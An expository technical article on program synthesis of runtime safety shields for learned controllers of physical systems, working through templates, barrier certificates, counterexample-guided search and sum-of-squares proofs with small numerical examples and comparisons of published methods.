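# Program Synthesis of Runtime Safety Shields for Learned Controllers

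## Runtime shields and what is needed to synthesize one

A runtime shield is a small program that runs beside a machine-learned controller. The controller proposes commands for a physical system, such as a drone or a car, and the shield checks each command before it reaches the motors. If a command could lead to an unsafe state, the shield sends a safer one instead. Engineers can write shields by hand or leave much of the work to program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from a description of what they must do. With synthesis, a person fixes the general shape of the shield and leaves some numbers or conditions blank. Software fills in the blanks and looks for a proof that the result keeps the system safe.

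### The control loop

At regular intervals, called time steps, a digital controller reads the state of the system (the numbers that describe its present condition) and computes a command. A common test case is the inverted pendulum, a rod that the controller must keep balanced upright on a pivot. Its state is its angle and angular velocity, and the command is a push to one side.

A dynamics model is a set of equations that gives the next state from the present state and the command. The laws of physics usually give rates of change instead, so *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) computes the next state as the present state plus the rate of change multiplied by the length of the time step. This assumes that the command stays constant during the step.

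Finally, the description needs a set of starting states, where a run may begin, and a set of unsafe states, which a run must never reach. Zhu and colleagues' pendulum starts within 20 degrees of upright and counts as fallen at 90 degrees, with matching limits on its angular velocity.

A much smaller system needs less arithmetic. Its state is a single number x, and its dynamics model is

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u,

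where u is the command. It may start anywhere with |x| ≤ 0.5, and it is unsafe when |x| exceeds 1. One can think of x as the distance from where the system ought to be, which grows by a fifth at every step unless a command pushes back. With u = 0 throughout, a start at 0.5 leads to 0.6, 0.72, 0.864 and then 1.037, so the system is unsafe at the fourth step. Nothing that happens in the first three steps breaks a rule.

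A learned controller is one obtained by training, usually a neural network that takes in the state and outputs a command. Researchers also call it a neural policy. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists robot arms, walking robots and autonomous driving among the uses.

### Why training for reward leaves unsafe states within reach

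Most of these networks are trained by reinforcement learning. The system runs many times, usually in simulation, and a reward function scores what happens. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected total score. Designers can subtract points for unsafe behavior, but *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) points out that penalties do not guarantee safety, even after training ends and the controller stops experimenting.

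Part of the problem is that the score is an average. Suppose a controller loses 100 points for each crash and crashes once in 1,000 runs. The crashes lower its average score by only 0.1, and taking a slightly faster route can make up for that.

Training runs also have a finite length, but safety must hold at every future step. In the small system, a network that learned the command u = −0.1x would slow the growth from 20 percent per step to 10 percent. From 0.5 the state would still climb, reaching 0.974 at the seventh step and 1.072 at the eighth, so no failure would occur in training runs of seven steps.

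Conditions can also change after training. Lv and colleagues consider an obstacle that appears after deployment, which the network never trained against and can steer into. Zhu and colleagues tested a similar change by keeping the pendulum network they had trained under the 90-degree limit and tightening the limit to 30 degrees, as one might for a Segway. In 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps each, the pendulum entered the unsafe region 41 times. With a shield it never did, and the shield replaced only 414 of the 5 million commands. Under the original limit, the shield had made no corrections. Failures this rare are easy to miss in testing. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes learned controllers as successful in many domains but prone to occasional catastrophic failures.

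### Placing a shield in the loop

A shield has two parts. The override rule is the test that decides whether the learned controller's command goes through, and the fallback controller is a simple controller that supplies the replacement when it does not. An intervention is one time step at which the shield replaces the command. For the small system, the loop with a shield looks like this:

```
repeat at every time step:
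    x = read_state()
    u = learned_controller(x)
    predicted = 1.2*x + u
    if predicted is outside the trusted set:
        u = fallback_controller(x)
    send_command(u)
```

The trusted set contains states from which the fallback controller can keep the system safe forever. It generally has to be smaller than the set of states that are not yet unsafe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed yet but can no longer avoid crashing. The paper also derives the exact boundary for an idealized vehicle whose acceleration and braking cannot exceed 1. At distance d from the obstacle, its highest safe approach speed is √(2d), so at a distance of 2 it can stop from a speed of 2 but not from a speed of 3. A shield that intervened only when the next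 state was a collision would therefore often intervene too late.

The program above uses only the state and the network's proposed command. Shi, He and colleagues (2024) emphasize in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* that neither building nor running a shield typically requires access to the network's weights. This matters when the network is a vendor's proprietary product or is too expensive to retrain. Hobbs and colleagues note that the safety proof also does not get harder as the network grows, and that engineers need not repeat it when the network changes. They caution that this kind of protection is no substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

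A shield can also sit in front of the learned controller and give it a list of safe commands to choose from. Könighofer and colleagues call this pre-shielding. They call the arrangement in the program above post-shielding, and consider it generally easier to add because it simply overwrites unsafe commands.

### The vocabulary of synthesis

To synthesize a shield, software must find a compatible fallback controller and trusted set. The search starts from a template, or sketch, which is a program or formula of fixed shape with unknowns, or holes, to fill in. For the small system, a template for the fallback controller might be u = θx, with the single unknown θ. Zhu and colleagues used a template with two unknowns for their pendulum, one multiplying the angle and one multiplying the angular velocity, and their search returned −12.05 and −5.87. Both values are negative, so when the pendulum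 leans right and is moving right, the command pushes it left.

The trusted set is usually an invariant, which is a set of states that contains all starting states and no unsafe state, and that the system never leaves under a given controller. With θ = −0.7, the small system obeys x(t+1) = 0.5x(t), so each step halves the state and the set |x| ≤ 1 is an invariant. Under u = 0 the same set is not an invariant, because the state 0.9 goes to 1.08. Invariants reduce a claim about all future time to a claim about one step, because a system that cannot leave the set in any single step can never leave it.

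A constraint solver is software that finds values satisfying given equations and inequalities, or reports that it found none. For example, it could return −0.7 when asked for a θ such that |(1.2 + θ)x| ≤ 1 whenever |x| ≤ 1. That problem is easy to solve by hand, but the pendulum is much harder. To describe its invariant, Zhu and colleagues suggest a polynomial with every term up to degree four in the two state variables, which has 15 unknown coefficients. If the solver finds no solution, the system may be unsafe, or the template may just have been too simple to express a proof.

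Counterexample-guided synthesis (CEGIS) is a loop in which software checks a candidate program and uses each failure it finds to choose the next candidate. Suppose the first candidate is θ = 0. The check finds that a start at 0.5 reaches 1.037 at the fourth step. This failure rules out every θ above about −0.011, since any such value makes the state grow fast enough to fail by the same step. If the next candidate is −0.1, the check finds a failure at the eighth step, which rules out every θ above about −0.11. A third candidate of −0.7 passes, with the invariant as its proof. The same loop can fill in blanks in things other than controllers. Lv and colleagues describe it for safety proofs, where software proposes a candidate proof, tests it against the required conditions and refines it with the counterexamples.

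### What makes one shield better than another

Shi and colleagues judge shields by their effectiveness (whether they keep the system safe), permissiveness (whether they avoid needless interventions) and efficiency (how much computation they need at runtime).

A shield must first be safe, which is easy if safety is the only goal. A shield that always used the fallback controller would be as safe as that controller, but it would lose the benefit of training a network. Zhu and colleagues cite experiments in which a robot under a linear controller (one that multiplies each state variable by a fixed number and adds up the results) could stand up but, unlike one under a well-trained network, could not learn to walk efficiently.

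Permissiveness is how seldom a shield replaces commands that would have been safe. In the small system with θ = −0.7, the set |x| ≤ 0.5 is also an invariant, so a shield could use it as its trusted set. That shield would be as safe as one built on |x| ≤ 1, but it would replace a command that took the state to 0.7, even though the fallback controller could bring the system back from there. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, describe the ideal shield for systems with finitely many states as one that forbids a command exactly when allowing it would make it impossible to guarantee safety. For systems with continuous states, the invariant a solver finds is often much smaller than the set of states from which some controller could recover, so the shield intervenes more than it has to. Shi and colleagues warn that needless interventions can make the system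 slower to settle into a steady state.

A shield uses time and memory at every step, which matters most on small computers, such as those in drones, and in vehicles that must react within a deadline. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) distinguishes shields that designers compute in advance from shields that do additional safety reasoning during operation. Synthesis does the computationally heavy search and proof before deployment, so the finished program has only a few formulas to evaluate. Lv and colleagues object that a shield must still intervene repeatedly near a new obstacle that stays in place, and they prefer to repair the controller and its safety proof once. They accept that shields suit temporary obstacles.

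### Where the idea comes from

Engineers were guarding complicated controllers with simple ones well before neural networks were widely used. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, presented the Simplex architecture, a way to replace control software while the system keeps running. They were concerned that factories and defense systems were stuck with outdated software because a faulty update could bring everything to a halt. Under Simplex, a trusted safety controller stands by while the new software runs. To demonstrate this, they had a personal computer balance an inverted pendulum and invited the audience to change the control program, even by introducing bugs. The changes could improve the control but not degrade it. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control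 system upgrades*, applied the method to a semiconductor manufacturing process.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) sums up the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity" and gives the Boeing 777 as an example. The 777 has its own sophisticated flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The newer controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the older one can handle.

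The complicated controller can even be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system then leveled the wings and pulled the aircraft up when it was less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) observe in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* that much of the work on Simplex assumes an already verified simple controller and correct switching logic. Both are hard to obtain, and they correspond closely to the two parts of a shield that synthesis tries to produce.

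Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, automated the construction for digital hardware, which has finitely many states. One example is a traffic light where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never both have green, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must briefly have red before green passes from one to the other. Their method builds a shield from such rules alone, so the shield works with any traffic light controller, including one whose source code is unavailable. They also required the shield to change the controller's output as little as possible, because a light that stays red in all directions would obey every rule but be useless.

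In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) brought shields into reinforcement learning and used them both during and after training. They too computed the shield from a finite model, a coarse abstraction of the learner's surroundings. But continuous systems have infinitely many possible states and actions, such as the angle of a pendulum and the push that corrects it. Zhu and colleagues extended shields to such systems in 2019, using a synthesized program as the fallback controller and basing the override rule on its invariant. Shi and colleagues later built Aegis to make these shields more permissive and run them with less computation. Meanwhile, control theorists have developed filters for continuous systems largely independently, and some of these filters compute the safe command closest to the proposed one at every step.

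### What synthesis takes as input

Some methods consult the learned controller during synthesis. Zhu and colleagues, for instance, search for a fallback controller whose commands resemble the network's, in the hope that the shield will then interrupt less often. The safety proof does not depend on that resemblance. It rests on what a person supplies:

- A dynamics model. For the small system this is x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u. For a real machine, engineers derive the equations from physics or infer them from experiments. The guarantee holds only relative to the model, and Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield cannot prevent an accident whose cause the model omits. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present software that automates much of the rest for finite models, and they still list the model as the requirement that remains.
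- A safety specification, which says where the system may start and where it must never go. Here that means |x| ≤ 0.5 for the starting states and |x| > 1 for the unsafe ones.
- A template for each part that the software has to find, such as u = θx for the fallback controller and |x| ≤ c for the invariant, with θ and c as the unknowns.

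## Templates: which parts of the shield are fixed and which are left blank

The templates u = θx and |x| ≤ c each leave one number blank, and both numbers are simple enough to work out by hand. Systems with more state variables need larger templates. Some designers leave only numbers blank in these, while others leave whole conditions blank, such as when a train may accelerate.

### Blank numbers

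Zhu and colleagues define a very small programming language for fallback controllers. An expression combines numbers and state variables by addition and multiplication. A condition states that an expression is at most zero. A program either returns an expression or tests a condition first, in which case it returns one expression if the condition holds and otherwise runs another program of the same kind. For a system with two state variables, an angle η and an angular velocity ω, the shield they build from this language looks like this:

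```
η2, ω2 = dynamics_model(η, ω, u)     # predicted next state
if c0*η2^4 + c1*η2^3*ω2 + ... + c14 > 0:
    u = θ1*η + θ2*ω
send_command(u)
```

The override rule contains the 15 unknown coefficients, c, of the degree-four invariant, and the fallback controller has two more unknowns, θ1 and θ2. A constraint solver finds the coefficients, and a random search finds θ1 and θ2.

The user does not have to plan any branches, because the synthesis adds one whenever the invariants found so far leave some starting states uncovered. Zhu and colleagues show this on an oscillator with position x and velocity y, which may start anywhere with |x| ≤ 2.5 and |y| ≤ 2. The search first returned the controller 0.39x − 1.41y, but its invariant did not contain the starting state (2.249, 2). A second search, begun from that state, returned 0.88x − 2.34y with its own invariant. The finished program uses the first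 controller inside the first invariant and the second controller in the rest of the second invariant. Only this combination has a proof that covers all starting states.

Shi and colleagues gave Aegis a smaller template:

```
K = θ1*η + θ2*ω
if abs(u - K) > λ:
    u = K
send_command(u)
```

This shield's unknowns are θ1, θ2 and the threshold λ. The shield computes the fallback controller's command K and overrides the network if the network's command differs from K by more than λ. It does not predict the next state.

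Shi and colleagues print the shields that both methods produced for a quadcopter. Zhu and colleagues' method gave this one:

```
η2, ω2 = dynamics_model(η, ω, u)
if  8.35*η2^4 - 0.01*η2^3*ω2 + 0.05*η2^2*ω2^2
  - 0.09*η2*ω2^3 + 1.25*ω2^4 + 2.24*η2^3
  + 0.07*η2^2*ω2 - 0.02*η2*ω2^2 + 0.22*ω2^3
  + 5.05*η2^2 - 3.08*η2*ω2 + 4.65*ω2^2
  - 1.89*η2 + 6.75*ω2 - 16.13 > 0:
    u = -0.12*η - 0.97*ω
```

Aegis gave this one:

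```
K = -0.48*η - 1.29*ω
if abs(u - K) > 0.59:
    u = K
```

The Aegis shield clearly takes less computation to run, but the two shields also block different commands. When the quadcopter is level and motionless, K is 0, so Aegis blocks every command stronger than 0.59, wherever it would lead. The polynomial shield allows a stronger command as long as the predicted state stays inside its region. The polynomial is also part of the safety proof, whereas Aegis proves only that the linear controller is safe and tunes its threshold, λ, in simulation.

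### Blank conditions

In *CESAR*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023) leave the conditions themselves blank. Their template lists the possible actions, and the software works out when each one is allowed. One example is a train at position p with speed v that must stay short of a point e, where its permission to use the track ends. It can accelerate at rate A or brake at rate B, and its controller makes a new choice at least every T seconds:

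```
start only where [invariant] holds
repeat at least every T seconds:
    choose any action whose condition holds:
        [condition 1]  ->  accelerate at rate A
        [condition 2]  ->  brake at rate B
```

The result is a control envelope, a program that states which commands are allowed in which states without choosing among them. The three blanks can hold any formula made of arithmetic comparisons, and CESAR derives them by symbolic reasoning. The invariant it finds is e − p > v²/(2B), meaning the remaining distance exceeds the braking distance. With B = 1, this gives the same speed limit, √(2d), that Hobbs and colleagues derived for their idealized vehicle. The condition for braking is "true", so braking is always allowed. The condition for accelerating requires enough room to speed up for T seconds and still stop. At 10 meters per second, with A and B both 1 meter per second squared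 and T one second, the train needs more than 50 meters to satisfy the invariant and more than 71 meters to accelerate, so at 60 meters it may only brake.

A, B and T remain symbols in the formulas, so synthesis has to be run only once for all trains of this kind. A polynomial with numerical coefficients, like the quadcopter's, is valid for only one set of physical constants.

Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, use a template between these extremes. Their system, REVEL, keeps the network safe during training as well as afterward. Its fallback controller divides the states into regions with straight boundaries and uses a different linear controller in each. With two regions, the shield is:

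```
if every state that could follow u is in [invariant]:
    send_command(u)
else if a1*η + a2*ω <= a3:
    send_command(θ1*η + θ2*ω)
else:
    send_command(θ3*η + θ4*ω)
```

The a's, the θ's, the invariant and the number of regions are all unknown. REVEL starts from a shield that a person has written. From time to time during training, it splits a region in two and fits a safe linear controller to each part. It keeps the split if the new shield imitates the current combination of network and shield more closely than the old one does. Zhu and colleagues' software instead adds a branch because a proof is missing.

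### How quickly the unknowns multiply

The number of coefficients in a full polynomial of degree d in n variables is the binomial coefficient C(n+d, d). Each term has one coefficient and can be written as a product of d factors, each either a variable or the number 1, in any order. In degree four, for example, η³ω is η·η·η·ω and η² is η·η·1·1. A degree-four polynomial therefore has 15 unknown coefficients with two variables, 70 with four and 4,845 with sixteen. A linear controller for sixteen variables has only 16 unknowns per command, or 17 with a constant term.

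Zhu and colleagues varied the degree of the invariant on three systems and stopped each search after two hours. The table lists their solving times alongside the number of unknowns calculated from the formula.

| System | State variables | Degree | Unknowns | Time to find an invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 2 | 6 | none found |
| | | 4 | 15 | 22.6 s |
| | | 8 | 45 | 23.6 s |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 2 | 15 | none found |
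| | | 4 | 70 | 24 s |
| | | 8 | 495 | 25.1 s |
| Platoon of eight cars | 16 | 2 | 153 | 172.9 s |
| | | 4 | 4,845 | 540.2 s |
| | | 8 | 735,471 | none found |

The pendulum and the single car probably failed at degree two because the template had too few terms to express a proof. The platoon failed at degree eight, where the solver had to set nearly three-quarters of a million coefficients. A template with many terms adds very little solving time for small systems but can make the search infeasible for large ones.

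The dynamics model can further increase the number of terms. One condition on the invariant compares the polynomial's values at the current and next states, so the solver has to substitute the model into the polynomial. The oscillator's model contains x³, so the substitution raises the polynomial's degree from four to twelve and the number of terms from 15 to as many as 91. With sixteen variables and a cubic model, the count could reach 30 million.

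The extra terms make the shield more permissive. Raising the degree from four to eight cut interventions by 24 percent for the pendulum but by only 4 percent for the self-driving car, where the shield's running-time overhead rose from 7 to 27 percent. Zhu and colleagues used degree four for their main experiments.

### What a failed search means

If a search finds that no values for a template's blanks work, a safe shield may still exist outside that template. For example, suppose the system x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u must keep |x| ≤ 1, and the template is u = k, where k is a constant. Two runs that start at 0.5 and −0.5 are 1 apart. The constant moves both equally, so the gap between them grows by a fifth at every step and reaches 2.07 after four steps. Two states that far apart cannot both satisfy |x| ≤ 1, so every value of k fails. However, u = −0.7x, which does not fit the template, keeps the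 system safe forever.

The invariant's template can cause the same problem, even when the controller is good. For example, no proof of the form c0 + c1x ≤ 0 works for u = −0.7x. The expression has to be positive at the unsafe states 1.1 and −1.1. Its value at 0 is the average of those two values, so it is also positive there, but it must be at most 0 there because 0 is a starting state. Adding a quadratic term solves this, since x² − 1 ≤ 0 works. Shi and colleagues had this problem when they set the degree to one to speed up Zhu and colleagues' method. The synthesis did not converge, and it could not have for a system like the pendulum, which is unsafe on both sides.

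When Zhu and colleagues' software fails, it retries with a smaller set of starting states around one point. If it fails even on a very small set, they cannot tell whether that starting state or the template caused the failure.

CESAR's template always has a solution, because an invariant that contains no states satisfies every requirement. It fails when the invariant is too small to be useful. Kabra and colleagues build invariants from fallback strategies that switch actions a limited number of times. They note that this misses the case of a car that has to keep its speed constant on a circular track, because the car can stay safe only by steering forever. For some systems they can prove that no larger invariant exists for the listed actions, which is much stronger evidence than a solver's failure to find one.

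### Who chooses the template

A person usually chooses the template, which takes some knowledge of both the machine and the solver. Zhu and colleagues concede that choosing a suitable template may need domain knowledge, but they reduce the burden by adding branches automatically and asking the user only for the highest degree of the invariant. Kabra and colleagues divide the work differently because they think engineers are good at describing a system and listing its actions, but find it hard to work out the exact conditions under which each action is safe. Anderson and colleagues require more manual work, since besides the first shield they wrote by hand a worst-case model for each of their ten test systems, in which straight-line upper and lower bounds replace curves such as sines.

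In *BarrierBench*, Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025) observe that specialists share much of this expertise informally, in ordinary language, and test whether language models have picked it up. Their 100 test systems have between one and eight state variables, and 68 need a controller as well as a safety proof. With a single prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41. It solved 90 when the software also retrieved similar solved problems, checked each proposal with constraint solvers and returned any failures to the model. When a proposal failed, the model first changed only its coefficients. If that did not help, it changed the terms, which amounts to choosing a new template.

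More recently, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, combined constraint solvers with Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and verified 81 of 105 systems. A single proposal without feedback succeeded on 60 percent. If the search runs out of time, they report the timeout and draw no conclusion about the system. Neither project builds complete shields, but a controller with a matching safety proof is most of what a shield needs.

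*Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (2026) also uses language models, on the grounds that polynomials of fixed degree restrict which proofs a search can find. A search can also start from an old proof. When Lv and colleagues repaired safety proofs for new obstacles on two test systems, the first two stages of their method timed out every time they started from the original proof. For the second and third obstacles, the first stage succeeded when they started from an already repaired proof.

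### Why the fallback controller is usually linear

Three of the four templates build the fallback controller from linear pieces. Zhu and colleagues hypothesize that keeping a system safe takes less skill than running it well, so a controller too crude to replace the network can still serve as its fallback. Their results support this, since a single linear controller was enough for 11 of their 15 test systems and the other four needed between two and four. Shi and colleagues add that linear controllers run quickly and suit the available proof methods. A linear controller also never raises the degree of a polynomial dynamics model, which limits the number of terms the solver must handle.

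But one linear controller is sometimes not enough. When Zhu and colleagues counted the pendulum as unsafe beyond 23 degrees, their software needed three branches, and they doubt that any single linear controller would be enough. Limits on the command can also rule out linear controllers. One of Cao and colleagues' examples requires each command to stay between −1 and 1 at every point of an infinite plane, and any linear controller other than zero breaks that limit far enough from the center. The language model proposed −x/(1 + x²) for each state variable x, whose magnitude never exceeds one half.

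Obstacles are harder still, because Aegis requires the safe states to form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between two safe states never passes through an unsafe one. An obstacle in the middle of a room makes the region non-convex. Zhu and colleagues' method does not have this restriction, although Shi and colleagues say it does. Its convexity concerns the coefficients: the average of two valid invariant polynomials is also valid. The region itself can have a hole, as with 1 − x² − y² ≤ 0, which describes everything outside a circle. In one of Anderson and colleagues' tests, a robot had to get past an unsafe box in the middle of its area, and the controller trained with REVEL went around it smoothly. When they kept the original handwritten shield throughout training, the robot also avoided the box, but its path bent sharply where the shield intervened.

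## Solving for an invariant that proves the fallback controller safe

Once the fallback controller is a fixed program, such as u = −0.7x, the dynamics model gives exactly one next state s′ for every state s. To prove that the controller keeps the system safe, synthesis software usually searches for a barrier certificate, a function E of the state that is positive on every unsafe state and at most zero on every reachable state.

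### Three conditions on one function

Zhu and colleagues require E to satisfy three conditions:

- **Unsafe condition:** E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s.
- **Start condition:** E(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state s.
- **Step condition:** E(s′) − E(s) ≤ 0 for every state s and the state s′ that follows it.

The start condition requires E to be at or below zero when a run begins, and the step condition requires that E never rise, so E stays at or below zero throughout the run. The states with E(s) ≤ 0 therefore form an invariant. The unsafe condition requires E to be positive at every unsafe state, so the run never reaches one.

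For the small system, take the template E(x) = c2x² + c0. Under u = −0.7x the next state is 0.5x, so E changes by −0.75c2x² in one step, and the step condition holds whenever c2 is at least zero. The start condition is hardest to satisfy at |x| = 0.5, where it requires c2/4 + c0 ≤ 0. The unsafe condition is hardest just beyond |x| = 1, where it requires c2 + c0 ≥ 0. If c2 were zero, c0 would have to be positive for one condition and at most zero for the other. The solutions are therefore all the pairs with c2 > 0 and

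−c2 ≤ c0 ≤ −c2/4.

These pairs all prove the controller safe, but they give different invariants. The invariant is |x| ≤ √(−c0/c2), so only the ratio matters and c2 can be set to 1. Then c0 = −0.25 gives |x| ≤ 0.5, just the starting states, and c0 = −1 gives |x| ≤ 1, the whole safe region. A solver that can return any valid solution might return the midpoint, −0.625, whose invariant is |x| ≤ 0.79. The resulting shield would needlessly replace a command that led to x = 0.9.

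Permissiveness therefore depends partly on which valid proof is chosen. In this example, a designer could have the solver minimize c0. With more state variables, no target is as obvious, because the invariant's volume is not a linear function of the coefficients. Designers then have to pick a linear substitute, such as the average value of E over the safe region.

### Removing the "for all"

The conditions require one finite set of coefficients that works for every state. Because there are infinitely many states, testing them individually can rule out a candidate but never confirm it. *PolyQEnt* (Chatterjee, Goharshady and colleagues, 2024) treats this "there exist coefficients such that for all states" form as a general problem, which also arises in automated proofs that a program terminates.

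One option is to give the whole formula to an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, which decides whether a logical formula containing arithmetic can be true. Some SMT solvers, including Z3, can eliminate the "for all" themselves, but this scales very badly. PolyQEnt first uses a theorem to replace the "for all" with many extra unknowns, then calls the SMT solver. Chatterjee and colleagues tested this on problems taken from a collection of 335 C programs, with a three-minute limit per problem, and found that it worked far better than giving the original formulas to Z3 or another solver, CVC5.

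When every expression is linear, the theorem is Farkas' lemma. It concerns linear inequalities that can all hold at once. Another linear inequality follows from them exactly when one can derive it by multiplying them by nonnegative numbers, adding up the results and, if necessary, loosening the bound. For example, suppose the set |x| ≤ 1 is to be an invariant under u = θx. The premises are x ≤ 1 and −x ≤ 1, and one of the conclusions needed is (1.2 + θ)x ≤ 1. Multiplying the premises by y1 and y2 and adding them gives

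(y1 − y2)x ≤ y1 + y2.

This proves the conclusion if y1 − y2 = 1.2 + θ and y1 + y2 ≤ 1. The state x no longer appears, so the solver only has to find θ and two nonnegative multipliers. Such multipliers exist exactly when θ lies between −2.2 and −0.2. For θ = −0.7, y1 = 0.5 and y2 = 0 satisfy both conditions. The other conclusion, −(1.2 + θ)x ≤ 1, works the same way with the multipliers swapped. If the premises also contain unknown coefficients, the multipliers are multiplied by those unknowns, so the problem is no longer linear.

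Polynomials need a different tool. A sum of squares can never be negative, so software can prove that a polynomial is nonnegative by writing it as one. Roux (2025), in *Numerical Computations and Proofs from Proof-Assistants to Aerospace Applications*, gives the example

p(x, y) = 2x⁴ + 2x³y − x²y² + 5y⁴.

Any such polynomial can be written as zᵀQz, where z lists the products x², y² and xy, and Q is a symmetric matrix. Matching the coefficients of p leaves only one number, q, free to vary:

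```
        2     q       1
Q  =    q     5       0
        1     0    -1 - 2q
```

The polynomial is a sum of squares if some q makes Q positive semidefinite, which means that vᵀQv is never negative for any vector v. The value q = 0 fails, because it puts −1 in the bottom right corner. The value q = −3 works, and it gives

p = ½(2x² − 3y² + xy)² + ½(y² + 3xy)².

Finding such a matrix is a semidefinite programming problem, for which efficient solvers exist. For a barrier certificate, the coefficients of E are additional unknowns in the same problem.

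The start and unsafe conditions apply to only some of the states. As in Farkas' lemma, the solver handles this by multiplying the inequalities that describe those states, but now the multipliers are themselves sums of squares. In the small system with c2 = 1, the starting states satisfy 0.25 − x² ≥ 0. With the constant 1 as multiplier,

−E(x) − (0.25 − x²) = −c0 − 0.25,

which is a nonnegative constant when c0 ≤ −0.25. For the unsafe states, E(x) − (x² − 1) = c0 + 1, which is nonnegative when c0 ≥ −1. The step condition holds because E(x) − E(0.5x) = 0.75x² is already a square. These calculations give exactly the range of solutions found above.

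A theorem by Mihai Putinar guarantees that suitable multipliers exist, but Chatterjee and colleagues note that the guarantee requires a bounded region and a strict inequality as the conclusion. The theorem also doesn't limit the degree of the multipliers, whereas a solver has to stop at some degree. Some polynomials, such as x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1, are never negative but are not sums of squares. A failed search is therefore only weak evidence that a controller is unsafe.

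Zhu and colleagues mention solving for the invariant with Farkas' lemma and an SMT solver, but they use sum-of-squares programming because it is faster. Sum-of-squares programming requires polynomials, so they replace functions such as sines with Taylor expansions, and the proof therefore applies to the approximate equations.

### Fixing the controller first

Sum-of-squares programming is fast because the problem is convex, which means that if two choices of coefficients satisfy the three conditions, their average does too. This holds because, for a fixed controller, the value of E at any state is a weighted sum of the coefficients.

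The need for convexity also explains why the step condition is stricter than the safety proof requires. The proof would still work if E(s) ≤ 0 merely implied E(s′) ≤ 0, which would let E rise as long as it did not cross zero. But two functions can each satisfy that implication while their average does not, so the solver's problem would no longer be convex.

Searching for the controller at the same time also makes the problem nonconvex, because the controller's unknowns multiply the invariant's. For the small system, E(x′) = c2(1.2 + θ)²x² + c0, and the product is harmless because dividing by c2 leaves the simple requirement |1.2 + θ| ≤ 1. The product does cause trouble with two state variables, as in a system made of two copies of the small one, with states x and y and commands u and v. Both states start within 0.5 of zero and must stay within 1.

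| Controller | Command u | Command v | Barrier certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.7x + 1.2y | −0.7y | x² + 3y² − 1 |
| B | −0.7x | −0.7y + 1.2x | 3x² + y² − 1 |
| Average of A and B | −0.7x + 0.6y | −0.7y + 0.6x | none exists |

Controller A is safe because its certificate falls by 0.75(x − 0.8y)² + 0.33y², a sum of squares, at each step and also meets the other two conditions. Controller B is the mirror image of A, so it is safe too. Under the average of the two, a run that starts at x = y = 0.5 grows by 10 percent per step and passes 1 at the eighth step. A solver that assumes the average of two solutions is also a solution could therefore return an unsafe controller. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by finding the controller with a separate random search and giving the constraint solver a finished program.

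### Safe regions with holes

Zhu and colleagues' method does not need a convex safe region, contrary to the remark by Shi and colleagues mentioned earlier, because the solver needs convexity in the coefficients. The term "convex barrier certificate" in Zhu and colleagues' paper can cause this confusion, but a footnote explains that it refers to averages of certificates.

A small example shows how the proof works when the safe region has a hole. If the two copies from before receive no commands, both states grow by a fifth at each step. The disk x² + y² < 1 is unsafe, like a pillar in the middle of a room, and the system can start anywhere between 1 and 2 units from the center. The function E = 1 − x² − y² is positive everywhere in the disk and at most zero on the starting states. It changes by −0.44(x² + y²) at each step, so the step condition also holds. The sum-of-squares method can prove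 all three conditions.

Zhu and colleagues also tested their method on a network trained for the self-driving task, with an obstacle added in the car's path. The network alone failed in 203 of 1,000 runs. Their software synthesized a new shield in 392 seconds, and the shielded car avoided every collision, with the shield replacing about 2 percent of the commands. The method may still fail in a region with many obstacles, because a low-degree polynomial cannot bend around all of them.

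### Linear programs for linear systems

Aegis proves its fallback controller safe without a template for the invariant. Shi and colleagues approximate the system with a linear model and describe the safe region by linear inequalities, which is why the region must be convex. They then compute the maximal output admissible set, which contains every state from which the controller will never break a limit.

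The computation uses linear programs, each of which finds the largest value of a linear expression under linear inequalities. It begins with the whole safe region and calculates the most extreme values the next state could reach. If the next state can break a limit, the software adds an inequality that excludes the states responsible, then checks one step further ahead. It stops when a further step adds no new inequality. Every remaining state then leads to a remaining state, so together they form an invariant.

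For the small system the computation stops immediately. The largest value of |0.5x| with |x| ≤ 1 is 0.5, so the set is |x| ≤ 1. Controller A from the table takes longer:

1. One step ahead, x can reach 1.7, so the software adds |0.5x + 1.2y| ≤ 1.
2. Two steps ahead, x can still reach 1.1, so it adds |0.25x + 1.2y| ≤ 1.
3. Three steps ahead, x can reach only 0.8, so it stops.

The resulting polygon has an area of 3.12, and the whole safe square has an area of 4. The invariant from the barrier certificate, x² + 3y² ≤ 1, has an area of 1.81. No invariant for controller A can be larger than the polygon, because the controller eventually breaks a limit from every state outside the polygon.

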